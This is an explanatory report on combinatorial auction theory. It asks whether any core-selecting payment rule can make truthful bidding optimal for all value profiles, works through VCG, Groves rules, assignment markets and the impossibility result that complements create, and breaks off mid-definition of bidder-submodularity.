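# Whether a core-selecting payment rule can make truthful bidding optimal for every profile of true values

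## The question: core payments, truthful bids and one rule for all values

A package auction, also called a combinatorial auction, is a sale of several items in which bidders may bid on combinations as well as single items. The best-known examples are government sales of radio spectrum, where a licence for one region can be worth more to a telephone company that also wins a neighbouring region. The auctioneer collects the bids, decides who gets what, and then uses a payment rule to compute how much each winner pays. Much of the theory concerns this rule.

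This report asks whether a single payment rule can meet two conditions whatever the bidders' true values are. The first is that bidders do best by reporting what the items are worth to them, without having to guess at their rivals' plans. The second is that the outcome is in the core, which means that no group of bidders can offer the seller a different deal that the seller and all of them prefer. In general, no rule can meet both conditions, though it is possible for some restricted classes of values.

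### Values, payoffs and what a group can earn

The standard model has one seller, a finite set of items and several bidders. Each bidder has a valuation, which gives the most the bidder would pay for each package of items. An empty package is worth nothing, and adding items never lowers a package's value. A profile lists one valuation for each bidder. The seller gets no value from keeping the items. A bidder's payoff is the value of what it wins minus what it pays, and the seller's payoff is the sum of the payments. Bidders with a hard budget limit do not fit this description.

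*Understanding the Relationship Between Core Constraints and Core-Selecting Payment Rules* (Fritsch, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example with two items for sale, A and B. Local bidder 1 wants only A and values it at 6. Local bidder 2 wants only B and values it at 7. A global bidder wants only the pair AB and values it at 9.

When the members of a group trade among themselves, their payments to one another cancel, so the group's total payoff depends only on who ends up with the items. The largest total value that a group S can create in this way is its coalitional value, w(S). A group without the seller has nothing to trade, so its coalitional value is zero. For groups that include the seller, the example gives these values:

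| Bidders trading with the seller | Best use of the items | Coalitional value |
|---|---|---|
| Local 1 | A to local 1 | 6 |
| Local 2 | B to local 2 | 7 |
| Global | AB to global | 9 |
| Local 1 and global | AB to global | 9 |
| Local 2 and global | AB to global | 9 |
| Both locals | A to local 1, B to local 2 | 13 |
| All three | A to local 1, B to local 2 | 13 |

An allocation is efficient if no other allocation creates more total value. Here the locals should win, since 6 + 7 = 13 is more than 9.

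### The Vickrey payments

In 1961 the economist William Vickrey proposed selling a single item to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid. If the bids are 10 and 8, the winner pays 8. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves later developed related ideas for public goods, and the combined rule for packages, often called VCG after the three of them, keeps the same logic: choose the efficient allocation, and charge each winner the value that its presence costs the other bidders. Write N for the seller and all bidders, vⱼ for bidder j's valuation and xⱼ* for the package j receives in the efficient allocation. Bidder i then pays

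pᵢ = w(N without i) − (sum of vⱼ(xⱼ*) over all bidders j other than i).

Subtracting this payment from vᵢ(xᵢ*) leaves bidder i with a payoff of w(N) − w(N without i), which is the amount the bidder adds to the total value.

In the example, if local 1 were absent, the most valuable allocation would give the items to the global bidder, who values them at 9. With local 1 present, the other bidders get a total value of 7, so local 1 pays 9 − 7 = 2. Similarly, local 2 pays 9 − 6 = 3. The global bidder wins nothing and pays nothing. Each local bidder has a payoff of 4, and the seller collects 5.

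Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, give a short proof that no bidder can gain by lying under this rule. The first term in the payment, w(N without i), depends only on the other bidders' reports, so bidder i cannot change it. Bidder i can influence the allocation, and its payoff rises and falls with the sum of its own true value and the others' reported values. If i reports truthfully, the auctioneer maximises that sum, so a false report cannot increase i's payoff. This holds whatever the others report, which makes truthful bidding a dominant strategy. Under mild conditions, no other efficient rule that sets losing bidders' payments to zero has this property.

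### The core, in payoffs and in payments

The weakness of the Vickrey outcome in the example is that the seller collects only 5, although the global bidder would have paid up to 9 for the same two items. If the global bidder offered 7, the seller would gain 2 by switching, and the global bidder would gain 2 by paying 7 for a pair it values at 9.

The core is the set of outcomes that no such deal can upset. Let πᵢ be the payoff of participant i. A list of payoffs is in the core if

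- the payoffs of everyone in N add up to w(N), and
- for every group S, the payoffs of the members of S add up to at least w(S).

The first condition requires the allocation to be efficient. The second requires that no group could earn more by leaving and trading on its own. Under the Vickrey rule the seller gets 5 and the global bidder gets 0, but their coalitional value is 9, so the second condition fails.

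For designing auctions it helps to restate all this in payments. Take the seller together with some group C of bidders. The seller's payoff includes everything the members of C pay, and their own payoffs subtract it again, so these payments drop out. What remains of the second condition is

payments by bidders outside C ≥ w(seller and C) − (value of what the members of C already win).

The right-hand side is the extra value that C could create if it also had the outsiders' items, so any set of winners must together pay at least what the remaining bidders would gain from having their items. Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm (2025), in *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions*, describe core prices as "group VCG prices" for this reason. For a single winner, the lower limit is that winner's Vickrey payment. The core adds a similar limit for every larger set of winners and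 requires that no bidder pays more than its value.

For the two locals the conditions are p₁ ≥ 2, p₂ ≥ 3 and p₁ + p₂ ≥ 9, with p₁ at most 6 and p₂ at most 7. The first two are redundant. If local 2 pays at most 7 and the total is at least 9, local 1 must pay at least 2, and by the same reasoning local 2 must pay at least 3. The core payments form a triangle with corners at (2, 7), (6, 3) and (6, 7). The seller's revenue is 9 along the edge from (2, 7) to (6, 3) and rises to 13 at (6, 7). The Vickrey point (2, 3) satisfies the two individual minimums exactly, but its total is 4 below the required 9.

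### Why sellers care

Ausubel and Milgrom defend the core as a standard of competition with a thought experiment in which several brokers compete to hire the seller and the bidders. Each broker keeps the value its team creates and pays wages out of it. Competition drives the brokers' profits to zero, and the wages that can result are exactly the payoffs in the core. If an outcome is outside the core, a rival broker could hire some group at higher wages and still make a profit.

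Day and Milgrom (2007), in *Core-Selecting Package Auctions*, explain the core in practical terms. If the outcome is not in the core for the bids received, some group of bidders offered more than the winners paid, and the auctioneer rejected the offer. A government auctioneer would have to explain this to the public. Goel, Khani and Paes Leme (2015), in *Core-competitive Auctions*, restate the core similarly for auctions where each bidder either wins or loses. The combined value that losers place on winning must not exceed the total paid by the winners they could replace.

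*Fair Combinatorial Auctions* (Maniyar, 2026) reports that this problem occurred in the US Federal Communications Commission's 2016–17 spectrum auction. One stage used the Vickrey rule to assign specific frequency blocks to the winners. In an area covering DeKalb, Illinois and Kenosha, Wisconsin, T-Mobile and U.S. Cellular bid a total of $12.2 million for their blocks and both paid zero, even though Dish Network had bid about $237,000 for one of U.S. Cellular's blocks.

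Core payments can be small. In this case, payments of only about $237,000 would have ruled out the side deal with Dish, against bids of $12.2 million. Payments can even be zero. In Maniyar's example, there are three identical licences and two buyers who want one each, at values of 10 and 8, so nobody is competing for the licences and zero payments are in the core. Core payments give the seller at least as much as the competition among bidders would support, which may be very little when competition is weak.

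Outcomes outside the core can also give both the seller and bidders a reason to manipulate the auction. Suppose the seller in the example disqualifies local 1 on a pretext. The global bidder then beats local 2 and pays a Vickrey price of 7, so disqualifying a winner raises revenue from 5 to 7. If the rule instead charged the smallest total in the core, revenue would be 9 with all three bidders and 7 after the disqualification, so the seller would have no reason to disqualify local 1. Day and Milgrom prove that this smallest total never falls when bids rise.

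Suppose that local 1 and local 2 are secretly the same firm, which values the pair at 13. Bidding under its own name, the firm would win both items and pay 9 under the Vickrey rule. Under two names it pays 2 + 3 = 5. If it bids 9 under each name, it pays zero, because neither name then appears to reduce the value the other bidders could obtain. The joint limit p₁ + p₂ ≥ 9 prevents this saving, because 9 is what the two locals would owe as a single bidder. Day and Milgrom show more generally that, among efficient auctions in which bidders report valuations, those that select core outcomes for the reports are exactly those in which no bidder can earn more than its Vickrey payoff by bidding under several names.

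### The core of what: true values or bids

An auctioneer sees only bids, not values, so "core-selecting auction" has come to mean two different things that are easily confused.

Day and Milgrom call an auction core-selecting if, for every profile of reports, the outcome is in the core computed from those reports, whether or not they are true. An auctioneer can check this condition, and it is easy to satisfy. *The Cost of Simple Bidding in Combinatorial Auctions* (2020) notes that if every winner pays its bid, the outcome is always in the core for reported values. Australia, Canada, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and several other countries have sold spectrum with rules that are core-selecting in this sense. Such rules have some practical use even if bidders shade their bids, because, as Prasad and colleagues point out, no group of bidders can make a meaningful complaint based on what they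 actually bid.

Goeree and Lien (2016), in *On the impossibility of core-selecting auctions*, use a stronger definition of "core-selecting". They call an auction core-selecting only if, for every profile of true values, its equilibrium outcome is in the core for those values. They write core* for the core for reported values.

An outcome can be in the core for the reported values but not for the true values. Suppose that winners pay their bids and that the locals in the example, hoping for a bargain, bid 3.5 and 5 instead of their true values of 6 and 7. Their bids add up to 8.5, so the global bidder wins and pays its bid of 9. This outcome is in the core for the reported values, but it isn't even efficient for the true values, because the items create a value of 9 when they could create 13. The seller and the two locals would all gain from undoing the sale.

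A seller who wants an outcome that will hold after the auction needs one that is in the core for bidders' true values, since bidders decide whether to strike a side deal by what the items are worth to them. Truthful bidding matters because it makes the core computed from bids the same as the core for true values.

A payment rule is truthful in the strict sense if an honest report is a best choice for each bidder whatever the others report, so a bidder needs no beliefs about its rivals. The Vickrey rule is truthful in this sense. A weaker requirement is a Bayesian equilibrium, in which each bidder knows its own value, has beliefs about how the others' values are distributed, and follows a strategy that does best on average given those beliefs and the others' strategies. Bids in such an equilibrium need not be honest.

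An outcome can be in the core for the reported values but not for the true values, even with a single item. Suppose two bidders have values drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 100, and the winner pays its own bid. In equilibrium each bids half its value. If the values are 90 and 80, the bids are 45 and 40, and the bidder with the higher value wins at 45. The outcome is efficient and in the core for the reported values, but it is not in the core for the true values, because the loser would have paid up to 80. The seller can infer this by doubling the losing bid. Goeree and Lien argue that when values are private, the true core still matters because a seller who can infer values from equilibrium bids may be tempted to go back on the result.

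### The question stated exactly

Let D be a domain, meaning the set of value profiles that the payment rule has to handle. The core already fixes the allocation, apart from ties, since only efficient allocations qualify. What remains open is the payments. Is there one payment rule p, a function of the reported profile alone, such that for every profile v in D

1. the efficient allocation with payments p(v) is in the core for v, and
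2. no bidder can raise its payoff by reporting some other valuation in place of its true one, whatever profile in D the others' reports belong to?

The second condition is that truthful bidding is a dominant strategy. When it holds, bidders report their true values, so the first condition applies to both the core defined by reported values and the core defined by true values.

The question is difficult because one rule must work for every profile. It is easy to show that each profile, taken separately, has some core payments. Goel and colleagues observe that each winner can pay its full value. The seller then receives all of w(N), and no group can create more than that. In the example, these payments are (6, 7).

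If a seller knew that the local bidders' values were 6 and 7 and the global bidder's was 9, it could offer A to local 1 at 4 and B to local 2 at 5, whatever they bid. The payments would add up to 9, which is in the core, and no bidder would have a reason to lie because the seller ignores the bids. But if the global bidder's value were 12, it could offer more than the winners pay at these prices, and if local 1's value were 3, local 1 would refuse to buy.

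A seller who does not know the profile has to learn it from the bids, so what a bidder pays at one profile affects what it might report at another. Charging winners their full reported values gives core payments at every profile, but local 1, whose value is 6, would do better to report 3, because the locals' total of 10 would still beat the global bidder's 9 and local 1 would pay 3 instead of 6. The Vickrey rule makes truthful bidding optimal at every profile, but its payments are in the core only at some. If the global bidder had valued the pair at 15, it would have won and paid 13, the most the locals could have offered the seller, and this payment is in the core. At values of 6, 7 and 9, the Vickrey payments are outside the core.

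The difficulty of the question depends on D. Each profile added to D brings new core conditions to satisfy and may bring new false reports to deter. A rule that works on a domain therefore works on every subset of it, so an impossibility on a small domain extends to every domain that contains it. Prasad and colleagues treat D as what the seller knows about the bidders before any bids arrive, which can range from nothing to the exact profile.

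## 1961–1986: The only truthful efficient rule, and a market where it is in the core

The Vickrey rule makes truthful bidding optimal on every domain, but its payments are not always in the core. On most of the domains that economists study, it is the only truthful and efficient rule, so a seller who wants core payments cannot switch to another rule that is also truthful and efficient.

### How Vickrey, Clarke and Groves arrived at the rule

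*Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (Vickrey, 1961) begins with a market in which a public agency buys a commodity from a few sellers and resells it to a few buyers. The agency needs true supply and demand curves to find the right quantities, but traders who know that their reports move the price have a reason to misreport. Vickrey proposed paying a seller, for each successive unit, the price that would have cleared the market if that seller had stopped at that unit, and charging buyers by the corresponding rule. No trader can then gain directly from a false report. But the agency pays sellers more than the competitive price and charges buyers less, so it needs public money to cover the gap. Vickrey doubted that anyone could justify running such a scheme in full, and went on to the auction of a single object, where charging the second-highest bid gives the same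 incentive without a subsidy.

*Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* (Clarke, 1971) deals with public goods such as street lighting, where people tend to understate what the good is worth to them and let others pay. Clarke's scheme assigns each person a share of the cost in advance, then adds or subtracts a charge based on how that person's report changes the decision.

In a yes-or-no example, a town decides whether to build a lamp that costs 90. Each of three residents has an assigned share of 30, and they value the lamp at 60, 20 and 15. These values total 95, so the town builds it. If the first resident had reported nothing, the scheme would have counted the assigned share of 30 instead, the total would have been 65, and the town would not have built the lamp. Because the first resident's report changes the decision, this resident pays the part of the cost that the others' reports don't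 cover, which is 90 − 35 = 55. The other two residents' reports don't change the decision, so each pays 30. The payments total 115. In Clarke's scheme, total contributions always cover the cost and usually exceed it.

Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, studied a company whose head divides resources among divisions based on their managers' reports. A manager who cares only about their own division's profit may send false information to get more resources. Groves proposed paying each manager their division's profit, plus the profit that the head expects all the other divisions to make, minus a constant. Each manager then has the same goal as the company, so the head doesn't need a way to check the reports.

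### Groves rules, and why they are truthful

In an auction, these ideas lead to payments of the form

pᵢ = hᵢ − (sum of vⱼ(xⱼ) over all bidders j other than i),

where x is the efficient allocation for the reports, vⱼ is the valuation that bidder j reports, and hᵢ is any amount that depends only on the other bidders' reports. Economists call this a Groves rule. The Vickrey rule is the case hᵢ = w(N without i).

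The earlier proof for the Vickrey rule also works for every Groves rule. Bidder i cannot change hᵢ, and the rest of its payoff is its own true value plus the others' reported values. The auctioneer maximises that sum when i bids truthfully. The proof holds whatever valuations are possible.

### The uniqueness theorem

In 1977 Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that only Groves rules are both truthful and efficient when bidders can have any valuations. Their proof relied on that very large domain. Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, asked whether other rules can also be truthful and efficient when the seller can exclude some valuations. There was a precedent, because Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting fails on some restricted domains.

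Holmström found that the Groves rules are usually still the only truthful and efficient rules when the domain of possible valuations is restricted. It is enough that a smooth path within the domain connects any two valuations a bidder might have. Every convex domain meets this condition, because it contains every weighted average of any two of its valuations. Ausubel and Milgrom's version for auctions also assumes that a bidder might value everything at zero and that losing bidders neither pay nor receive anything. Under these assumptions, the Vickrey rule is the only truthful and efficient rule.

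The proof compares a bidder's outcomes at slightly different valuations. It fixes a truthful and efficient rule and the other bidders' reports, then scales the bidder's valuation v by a number t between 0 and 1. Let x(t) be the package the bidder wins when its valuation is tv, and let U(t) be its payoff from reporting that valuation truthfully.

A bidder at t could pretend to be at s. It would win x(s) at the price meant for s, and since it values that package at t·v(x(s)) and not s·v(x(s)), its payoff would be U(s) + (t − s)·v(x(s)). Truthfulness means that this is no better than U(t). The same comparison with s and t exchanged gives a limit on the other side, so for s below t,

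(t − s)·v(x(s)) ≤ U(t) − U(s) ≤ (t − s)·v(x(t)).

For small steps the two limits close in on each other, and adding up the steps from 0 to 1 gives

U(1) − U(0) = ∫₀¹ v(x(t)) dt.

This is an instance of the envelope theorem. The right-hand side depends only on what the bidder wins at each t, which efficiency determines, so U(1) − U(0) is the same under every truthful and efficient rule. At t = 0 the bidder loses and pays nothing, so U(0) = 0. Therefore U(1), and hence the payment, is the same under every such rule.

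In the earlier example, local bidder 1 values item A at 6, the other local bidder's value is 7, and the global bidder's is 9. If local 1's value shrinks to 6t, the locals still win when 6t + 7 > 9, or t > 1/3. The integral, which gives local 1's payoff, is 6 × (1 − 1/3) = 4. Local 1 therefore pays 6 − 4 = 2, which is the Vickrey payment. Another truthful and efficient rule can charge local 1 a different amount only if it breaks one of the assumptions.

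### What each assumption does

Requiring a smooth path rules out gaps between possible valuations. Suppose there is one item, a rival values it at 4, and a bidder values it at either 0 or 10. The seller can charge this bidder any price from 0 to 10 for winning, and the bidder still has no reason to lie. If every value from 0 to 10 is possible, the bidder has to win with a value just above 4 and lose with a value just below 4. All winning reports must have the same price, because otherwise the bidder would choose the cheapest, and only a price of 4 makes winning worthwhile at every value above 4 and at none below it. Even without gaps, a truthful rule outside the Groves family can exist if the path is not smooth. Holmström constructed an example of this in which smoothness fails at only a single point for each decision.

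The zero valuation gives the integral a known starting point. Without it, the theorem determines how a bidder's payoff changes from one valuation to another, but not the payoff itself. A seller who knows that a bidder's values cannot be as low as zero may then be able to charge more than the Vickrey payment.

The assumption about losers excludes fees that depend only on rivals' bids. Such a fee would not change bidder i's incentive to be honest, since bidder i cannot influence it. Any rule with core payments satisfies this assumption. A loser adds nothing to the total value, so the other participants could create all of w(N) without it, and the loser's payoff in the core is therefore at most zero. That payoff cannot be negative either, because a bidder can always stay out.

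A core-selecting rule that makes truthful bidding optimal must be efficient and charge losers nothing. On any domain with smooth paths and the zero valuation, the Vickrey rule is the only candidate, so the question becomes whether Vickrey payments are in the core at every profile. If they are outside the core at even one profile, such as the one with values of 6, 7 and 9, no payment rule can be both core-selecting and truthful on the whole domain.

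Ausubel and Milgrom also show that no winner pays less in a core outcome than its Vickrey payment. A Vickrey outcome that is in the core is therefore the core outcome that every bidder likes best. If the Vickrey outcome is not in the core, the seller's revenue is lower than in every core outcome.

### The assignment market

Vickrey's 1961 paper described a multi-item sale in which his payments are always in the core. If there are m identical objects and each bidder wants only one, the price can rise until m bidders remain, and each pays the highest value among the losers. Vickrey pointed out that this works only when the objects are identical, since otherwise someone has to decide who chooses first.

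Shapley and Shubik (1971), in *The Assignment Game I*, studied a market for houses that differ. Each owner has one house to sell, each buyer wants one, and buyers may disagree about which is better. Only pairs of one owner and one buyer matter for the core, because a larger group can do no better than split into pairs that trade. An outcome is therefore in the core if the payoffs add up to the largest total gain from trade and no owner and buyer together receive less than they could gain by trading with each other.

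Such an outcome always exists, and the proof uses linear programming. Finding the most valuable assignment of houses to buyers is a linear problem that has a whole-number solution even if it allows fractions of houses. Every linear problem has a companion, called its dual. Here the dual is to find the smallest total of payoffs that gives every pair of an owner and a buyer at least what the two could gain by trading. The two problems have the same optimal value, so payoffs that solve the dual add up to exactly what the market can create, and they are in the core. Shapley and Shubik also show that each core outcome corresponds to market-clearing prices, one for each house. At these prices, no buyer would do better with a different house than the one the efficient assignment gives them.

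In an auction, one seller owns all the items. Merging separate owners into one seller removes the groups that contain only some of the owners and adds no new groups, so market-clearing prices still give a core outcome.

### A worked example

Two items, A and B, are for sale to three bidders, and each bidder wants at most one of them.

| Bidder | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 |
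| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |

The efficient allocation gives A to bidder 1, who values it at 8, and B to bidder 2, who values it at 6, for a total of 14. Without bidder 1, the best allocation would give A to bidder 2 and B to bidder 3, worth 10, so bidder 1 pays 10 − 6 = 4. Without bidder 2, it would give A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 3, worth 12, so bidder 2 pays 12 − 8 = 4. The payoffs are 4 for bidder 1, 2 for bidder 2, 0 for bidder 3 and 8 for the seller.

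Only the eight groups that include the seller need checking:

| Group | Best use of the items | Value it can create | Its payoffs at Vickrey payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller alone | None | 0 | 8 |
| Seller and 1 | A to 1 | 8 | 12 |
| Seller and 2 | Either item to 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Seller and 3 | B to 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Seller, 1 and 2 | A to 1, B to 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Seller, 1 and 3 | A to 1, B to 3 | 12 | 12 |
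| Seller, 2 and 3 | A to 2, B to 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Everyone | A to 1, B to 2 | 14 | 14 |

No group could create more than it already gets, so the Vickrey outcome is in the core.

Prices of 4 for each item also clear the market. Bidder 1 gains 4 from A and only 1 from B, bidder 2 gains 2 from either, and bidder 3 gains nothing from B and would lose by buying A. No lower prices would clear the market, because bidder 3 would want B if it cost less than 4, and bidder 2 would want A instead of B if A cost less than B.

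The core of the auction contains every pair of payments in which bidder 1 pays from 4 to 8 and bidder 2 pays from 4 to 6. Some of these pairs are not market-clearing prices. For example, if bidder 1 pays 4 for A and bidder 2 pays 6 for B, bidder 2 would rather have A at 4. If A had its own owner, that owner and bidder 2 could both gain by trading with each other, but a seller who owns both items and already collects 10 has no reason to make that deal.

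### Why the two sets of prices always agree

*Elicitation of Honest Preferences for the Assignment of Individuals to Positions* (Leonard, 1983) proved that when each bidder wants only one item, charging the lowest market-clearing prices makes truthful reports optimal, because these prices are the Vickrey payments. A bidder who wants only one item still wants only one after its values are scaled down, so the uniqueness theorem applies here too, and no other truthful rule gives core payments.

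Market-clearing prices give a core outcome, and in any core outcome, every winner pays at least its Vickrey payment. The lowest market-clearing prices are therefore at least as high as the Vickrey payments, which is one half of the argument.

The other half comes from what keeps the price of bidder 1's item from falling. In the example, bidder 2 is indifferent between A and B at these prices and would switch to A if A became cheaper. The price of B cannot fall along with it because bidder 3 would then want B. If bidder 1 left, the others could move up this chain, with bidder 2 taking A and bidder 3 taking B. Bidder 2 would gain no value from the move, and bidder 3 would gain 4, the price of A. In general, such a chain ends with either a bidder who has no item or an item whose price is zero. Each bidder's change in value along the chain equals the difference between the prices of their new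 and old items, so these changes add up to the price of the first item. The others would therefore gain at least that much if bidder 1 left, so the Vickrey payment is at least as high as the price.

In 1986 Gabrielle Demange, David Gale and Marilda Sotomayor described an ascending auction that finds these prices. Bidders name the items they like best at the current prices, and the auctioneer raises the prices of a smallest set of items that too many bidders want. In the example, when prices start at zero, bidder 1 asks for A, bidder 3 asks for B and bidder 2 would take either, so three bidders want two items. Both prices rise together to 4, where bidder 3 is willing to leave with nothing.

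A theorem that Shapley and Shubik report explains why the Vickrey outcome is in the core in this market. Buyers are substitutes, meaning that a buyer adds less to the total value of a group when another buyer is already in it. Suppose the bidders outside some group leave one at a time. Each departure lowers the total value by at least that bidder's Vickrey payoff, which is the value lost when only that bidder leaves. The outsiders' Vickrey payoffs therefore add up to no more than the value lost when they all leave, so the group is left with at least its coalitional value. In the example, bidder 1's departure lowers the total from 14 to 10, a loss of 4. Bidder 2's departure then lowers it from 10 to 4, a loss of 6, which is more than bidder 2's Vickrey payoff of 2.

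The pattern is reversed with two local bidders and a global bidder. When local 1 leaves, the total falls from 13 to 9. When local 2 then leaves, the total stays at 9 because the global bidder already has both items. The two departures together reduce the total by only 4, but the locals' Vickrey payoffs add up to 8, so the outcome is outside the core. Vickrey payments are in the core whenever the items are substitutes for every bidder, which includes the case where each bidder wants only one item.

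The one-item result still holds when a bidder's willingness to pay depends on how much money it has left, so its payoff is not simply value minus payment. *Incentives and Efficiency in Matching with Transfers* (Tierney, 2022) describes a 2015 theorem by Shuhei Morimoto and Shigehiro Serizawa that, in this setting, charging the lowest market-clearing prices is the only efficient and truthful rule that lets bidders stay out and pays no subsidies. When bidders can buy packages, no rule has all these properties.

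### Truthful for bidders, but not for the seller

So far, this section has considered only the bidders' incentives. Suppose the seller in the example can also report a value for keeping an item, and the rule treats this report like another bid. The items are worth nothing to the seller, but it claims A is worth 7. Bidder 1 still wins A, because its bid of 8 is higher, but now pays 7 instead of 4. Bidder 2 still pays 4, so revenue rises from 8 to 11.

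Alvin Roth proved in 1982 that, in matching without money, no rule can always select a stable matching and also make honest rankings optimal for everyone. In the standard model, men and women rank each other, and a matching is stable if nobody would rather be single than keep their partner and no man and woman prefer each other to the partners they have. Day and Milgrom draw the parallel with auctions, where a core outcome is the counterpart of a stable matching.

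An example with four people shows that somebody can gain by lying whichever stable matching the rule selects. Adam prefers Clara to Dora, and Ben prefers Dora to Clara. Clara prefers Ben to Adam, and Dora prefers Adam to Ben. Everyone would rather have either partner than stay single. In one of the two stable matchings, both men get their first choice, and in the other both women do. If the rule picks the men's favourite, Clara can claim that she would rather be single than be with Adam. The only stable matching for the reported rankings then pairs her with Ben. If the rule picks the women's favourite, Adam can get Clara by claiming that he would rather be single than be with Dora.

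A rule that always picks the men's favourite stable matching makes truthful reporting optimal for men but not always for women. Similarly, charging the lowest market-clearing prices makes truthful reporting optimal for bidders but not always for the seller. As Day and Milgrom note, matching theorists usually assume that everyone acts strategically, while auction theorists often assume that the seller does not. The positive result for the assignment market depends on this assumption about the seller.

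Vickrey's marketing agency made truthful reporting optimal for both buyers and sellers, but it required a subsidy. If a seller's cost is 4 and a buyer's value is 10, the buyer pays 4 and the seller receives 10. Each gains 6 from a trade that creates only 6, so the agency has to supply the other 6. Core payoffs cannot include such a subsidy, because they add up to exactly what the participants create.

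## 2002–2006: Why complements make a truthful core rule impossible

When each bidder wants only one item, Vickrey payments are always in the core. If even one bidder wants a package, the payments can be far outside the core. In an example by Ausubel and Milgrom, a government sells two spectrum licences. Bidder 1 wants only the pair and would pay $2 billion for it. Bidders 2 and 3 each want one licence and would pay $2 billion for either.

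The efficient allocation gives one licence each to bidders 2 and 3, for a total value of $4 billion. If bidder 2 were absent, the best total would be $2 billion, whether the pair went to bidder 1 or a single licence went to bidder 3. Bidder 3 gets $2 billion of value when bidder 2 is present, so bidder 2's presence does not reduce the others' total value, and bidder 2 pays nothing. Bidder 3 pays nothing for the same reason, so the government collects no revenue.

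This happens because bidder 1 regards the licences as complements, not because competition is lacking. If the government had sold the two licences as a single lot, three bidders would each have been willing to pay $2 billion for it. If bidder 1 would instead pay $1 billion for each licence separately and $2 billion for both, bidders 2 and 3 would still win, but each would take a licence that bidder 1 values at $1 billion. Each would therefore pay $1 billion, and the outcome would be in the core.

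The rule also lets losing bidders gain by colluding. If bidders 2 and 3 in the original example valued a licence at only $0.5 billion each, bidder 1 should win. But if they both bid $2 billion, each still wins a licence for nothing. The rule can also discourage useful mergers. Suppose that bidders 2 and 3 have their original values, and that merging would make the pair of licences worth $4 billion plus X to them. As separate bidders they pay nothing, but the merged firm would pay $2 billion, so they will merge only if X is more than $2 billion.

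### Each bidder's best core outcome

Bidder i's Vickrey payoff is w(N) − w(N without i), the amount the bidder adds to the total value. Ausubel and Milgrom prove that this is also the highest payoff the bidder can get in any core outcome.

If bidder i received more than its Vickrey payoff, everyone else together would have less than w(N without i). They can create that much without i, so the outcome would not be in the core. Bidder i can receive its full Vickrey payoff in the core if the seller receives w(N without i) and every other bidder receives zero. Any group containing the seller and i then has w(N), the most any group can create. Any group containing the seller but not i has w(N without i), which is at least as much as it can create.

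In the example with values of 6, 7 and 9, local 1's best core outcome is to pay 2 while local 2 pays 7, and local 2's best is to pay 3 while local 1 pays 6. Either local can have a payoff of 4 in the core, but not both, because their values total 13 and the seller must get at least 9, which leaves at most 4 for them to share.

The Vickrey outcome is therefore in the core exactly when a single core outcome is best for all bidders at once. If the Vickrey outcome is in the core, every bidder gets its highest core payoff there. Conversely, if some core outcome is best for every bidder, it gives each bidder its Vickrey payoff and so is the Vickrey outcome. When no such outcome exists, the bidders' interests conflict within the core. With values of 6, 7 and 9, every pair of payments from (2, 7) to (6, 3) that totals 9 is bidder-optimal, meaning that no other core outcome helps one local without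 hurting the other.

### The direct proof

Suppose a payment rule gives core outcomes for all reports and makes truthful bidding optimal. When the two locals have values of 6 and 7 and the global bidder has a value of 9, the locals must win and pay at least 9 in total. Since 2 + 3 is less than 9, either local 1 pays more than 2 or local 2 pays more than 3.

Suppose local 1 pays 4 when it reports truthfully. If it reports a value of 3 instead, the locals' reported total is 3 + 7 = 10, which still beats the global bidder's 9, so local 1 still wins A. A core outcome for these reports cannot charge local 1 more than the 3 it reported. Local 1 therefore saves at least 1 by lying, and truthful bidding is not optimal. The same argument works for any payment above 2, because local 1 can report a value between 2 and that payment.

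If local 2 pays more than 3, it can instead report a value between 3 and that payment. The locals still win, because local 1's bid of 6 plus any bid above 3 is more than 9, and local 2 pays less than before. Either way, one of the locals gains by lying, so no core-selecting rule can make truthful bidding optimal for every profile of true values.

The argument extends to every profile at which the Vickrey outcome is outside the core. Suppose bidder i lowers its reported value for every package by the same amount d, reporting zero for any package worth less than d. If d is slightly less than i's Vickrey payoff, the reported total with i winning is w(N) − d, which still exceeds w(N without i). Bidder i therefore wins the same package, ties aside, and pays at most its reported value, so its true payoff is at least d. A truthful rule must give i at least as much for an honest report. Since d can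 be arbitrarily close to the Vickrey payoff, the rule must give every bidder at least its Vickrey payoff. No core outcome gives a bidder more than that, so a truthful core-selecting rule must give exactly the Vickrey payoffs, which is impossible when they are outside the core.

In a 2001 draft of *Ascending Auctions with Package Bidding*, published in 2002, Ausubel and Milgrom use such lowered reports to study an auction in which software agents raise bids for the bidders. Othman and Sandholm note in *Envy Quotes and the Iterated Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auction* (2010) that core-selecting auctions are truthful only when the Vickrey outcome is in the core, and they credit this result to a 2009 version of Goeree and Lien's paper.

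### How few reports the proof needs

The direct proof does not use Holmström's uniqueness theorem. It needs no smooth path between valuations, and it does not matter whether a bidder might value everything at zero. It only requires that the domain contain the lower reports. Three profiles are enough:

| Local 1's value | Local 2's value | Global bidder's value | What the core requires |
|---|---|---|---|
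| 6 | 7 | 9 | The locals pay at least 9 in total |
| 3 | 7 | 9 | Local 1 pays at most 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 9 | Local 2 pays at most 4 |

The locals win at all three profiles. At the first, a truthful rule can charge local 1 at most 3, because it could report 3, and local 2 at most 4, because it could report 4. The total is then at most 7, less than the required 9.

The proof may fail if the seller can rule out low values. Suppose the global bidder's value is known to be 9, local 1's is never below 4, and local 2's is never below 5. The seller can then charge the locals fixed prices of 4 and 5, which are in the core at every possible profile, and the locals gain nothing by lying. The proof also requires a lower report that is still high enough to win. If local 1's value could only be 6 or 1, reporting 1 would lose the item, so the option of reporting 1 would not limit what the seller can charge.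 Prasad and colleagues later generalised the impossibility result to account for what the seller knows about possible values.

### When larger groups gain less from a new bidder

Ausubel and Milgrom next ask when a seller can be sure that the Vickrey outcome will be in the core, even without knowing which of the possible bidders will take part. The answer depends on how much a bidder adds to groups of different sizes. Write S + i for the group S joined by bidder i. The coalitional value w is bidder-submodular if, for all groups S and T that include the seller, with S contained in T, and every bidder i outside T,

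w(T + i) − w(T) ≤ w(S + i) − w(S).

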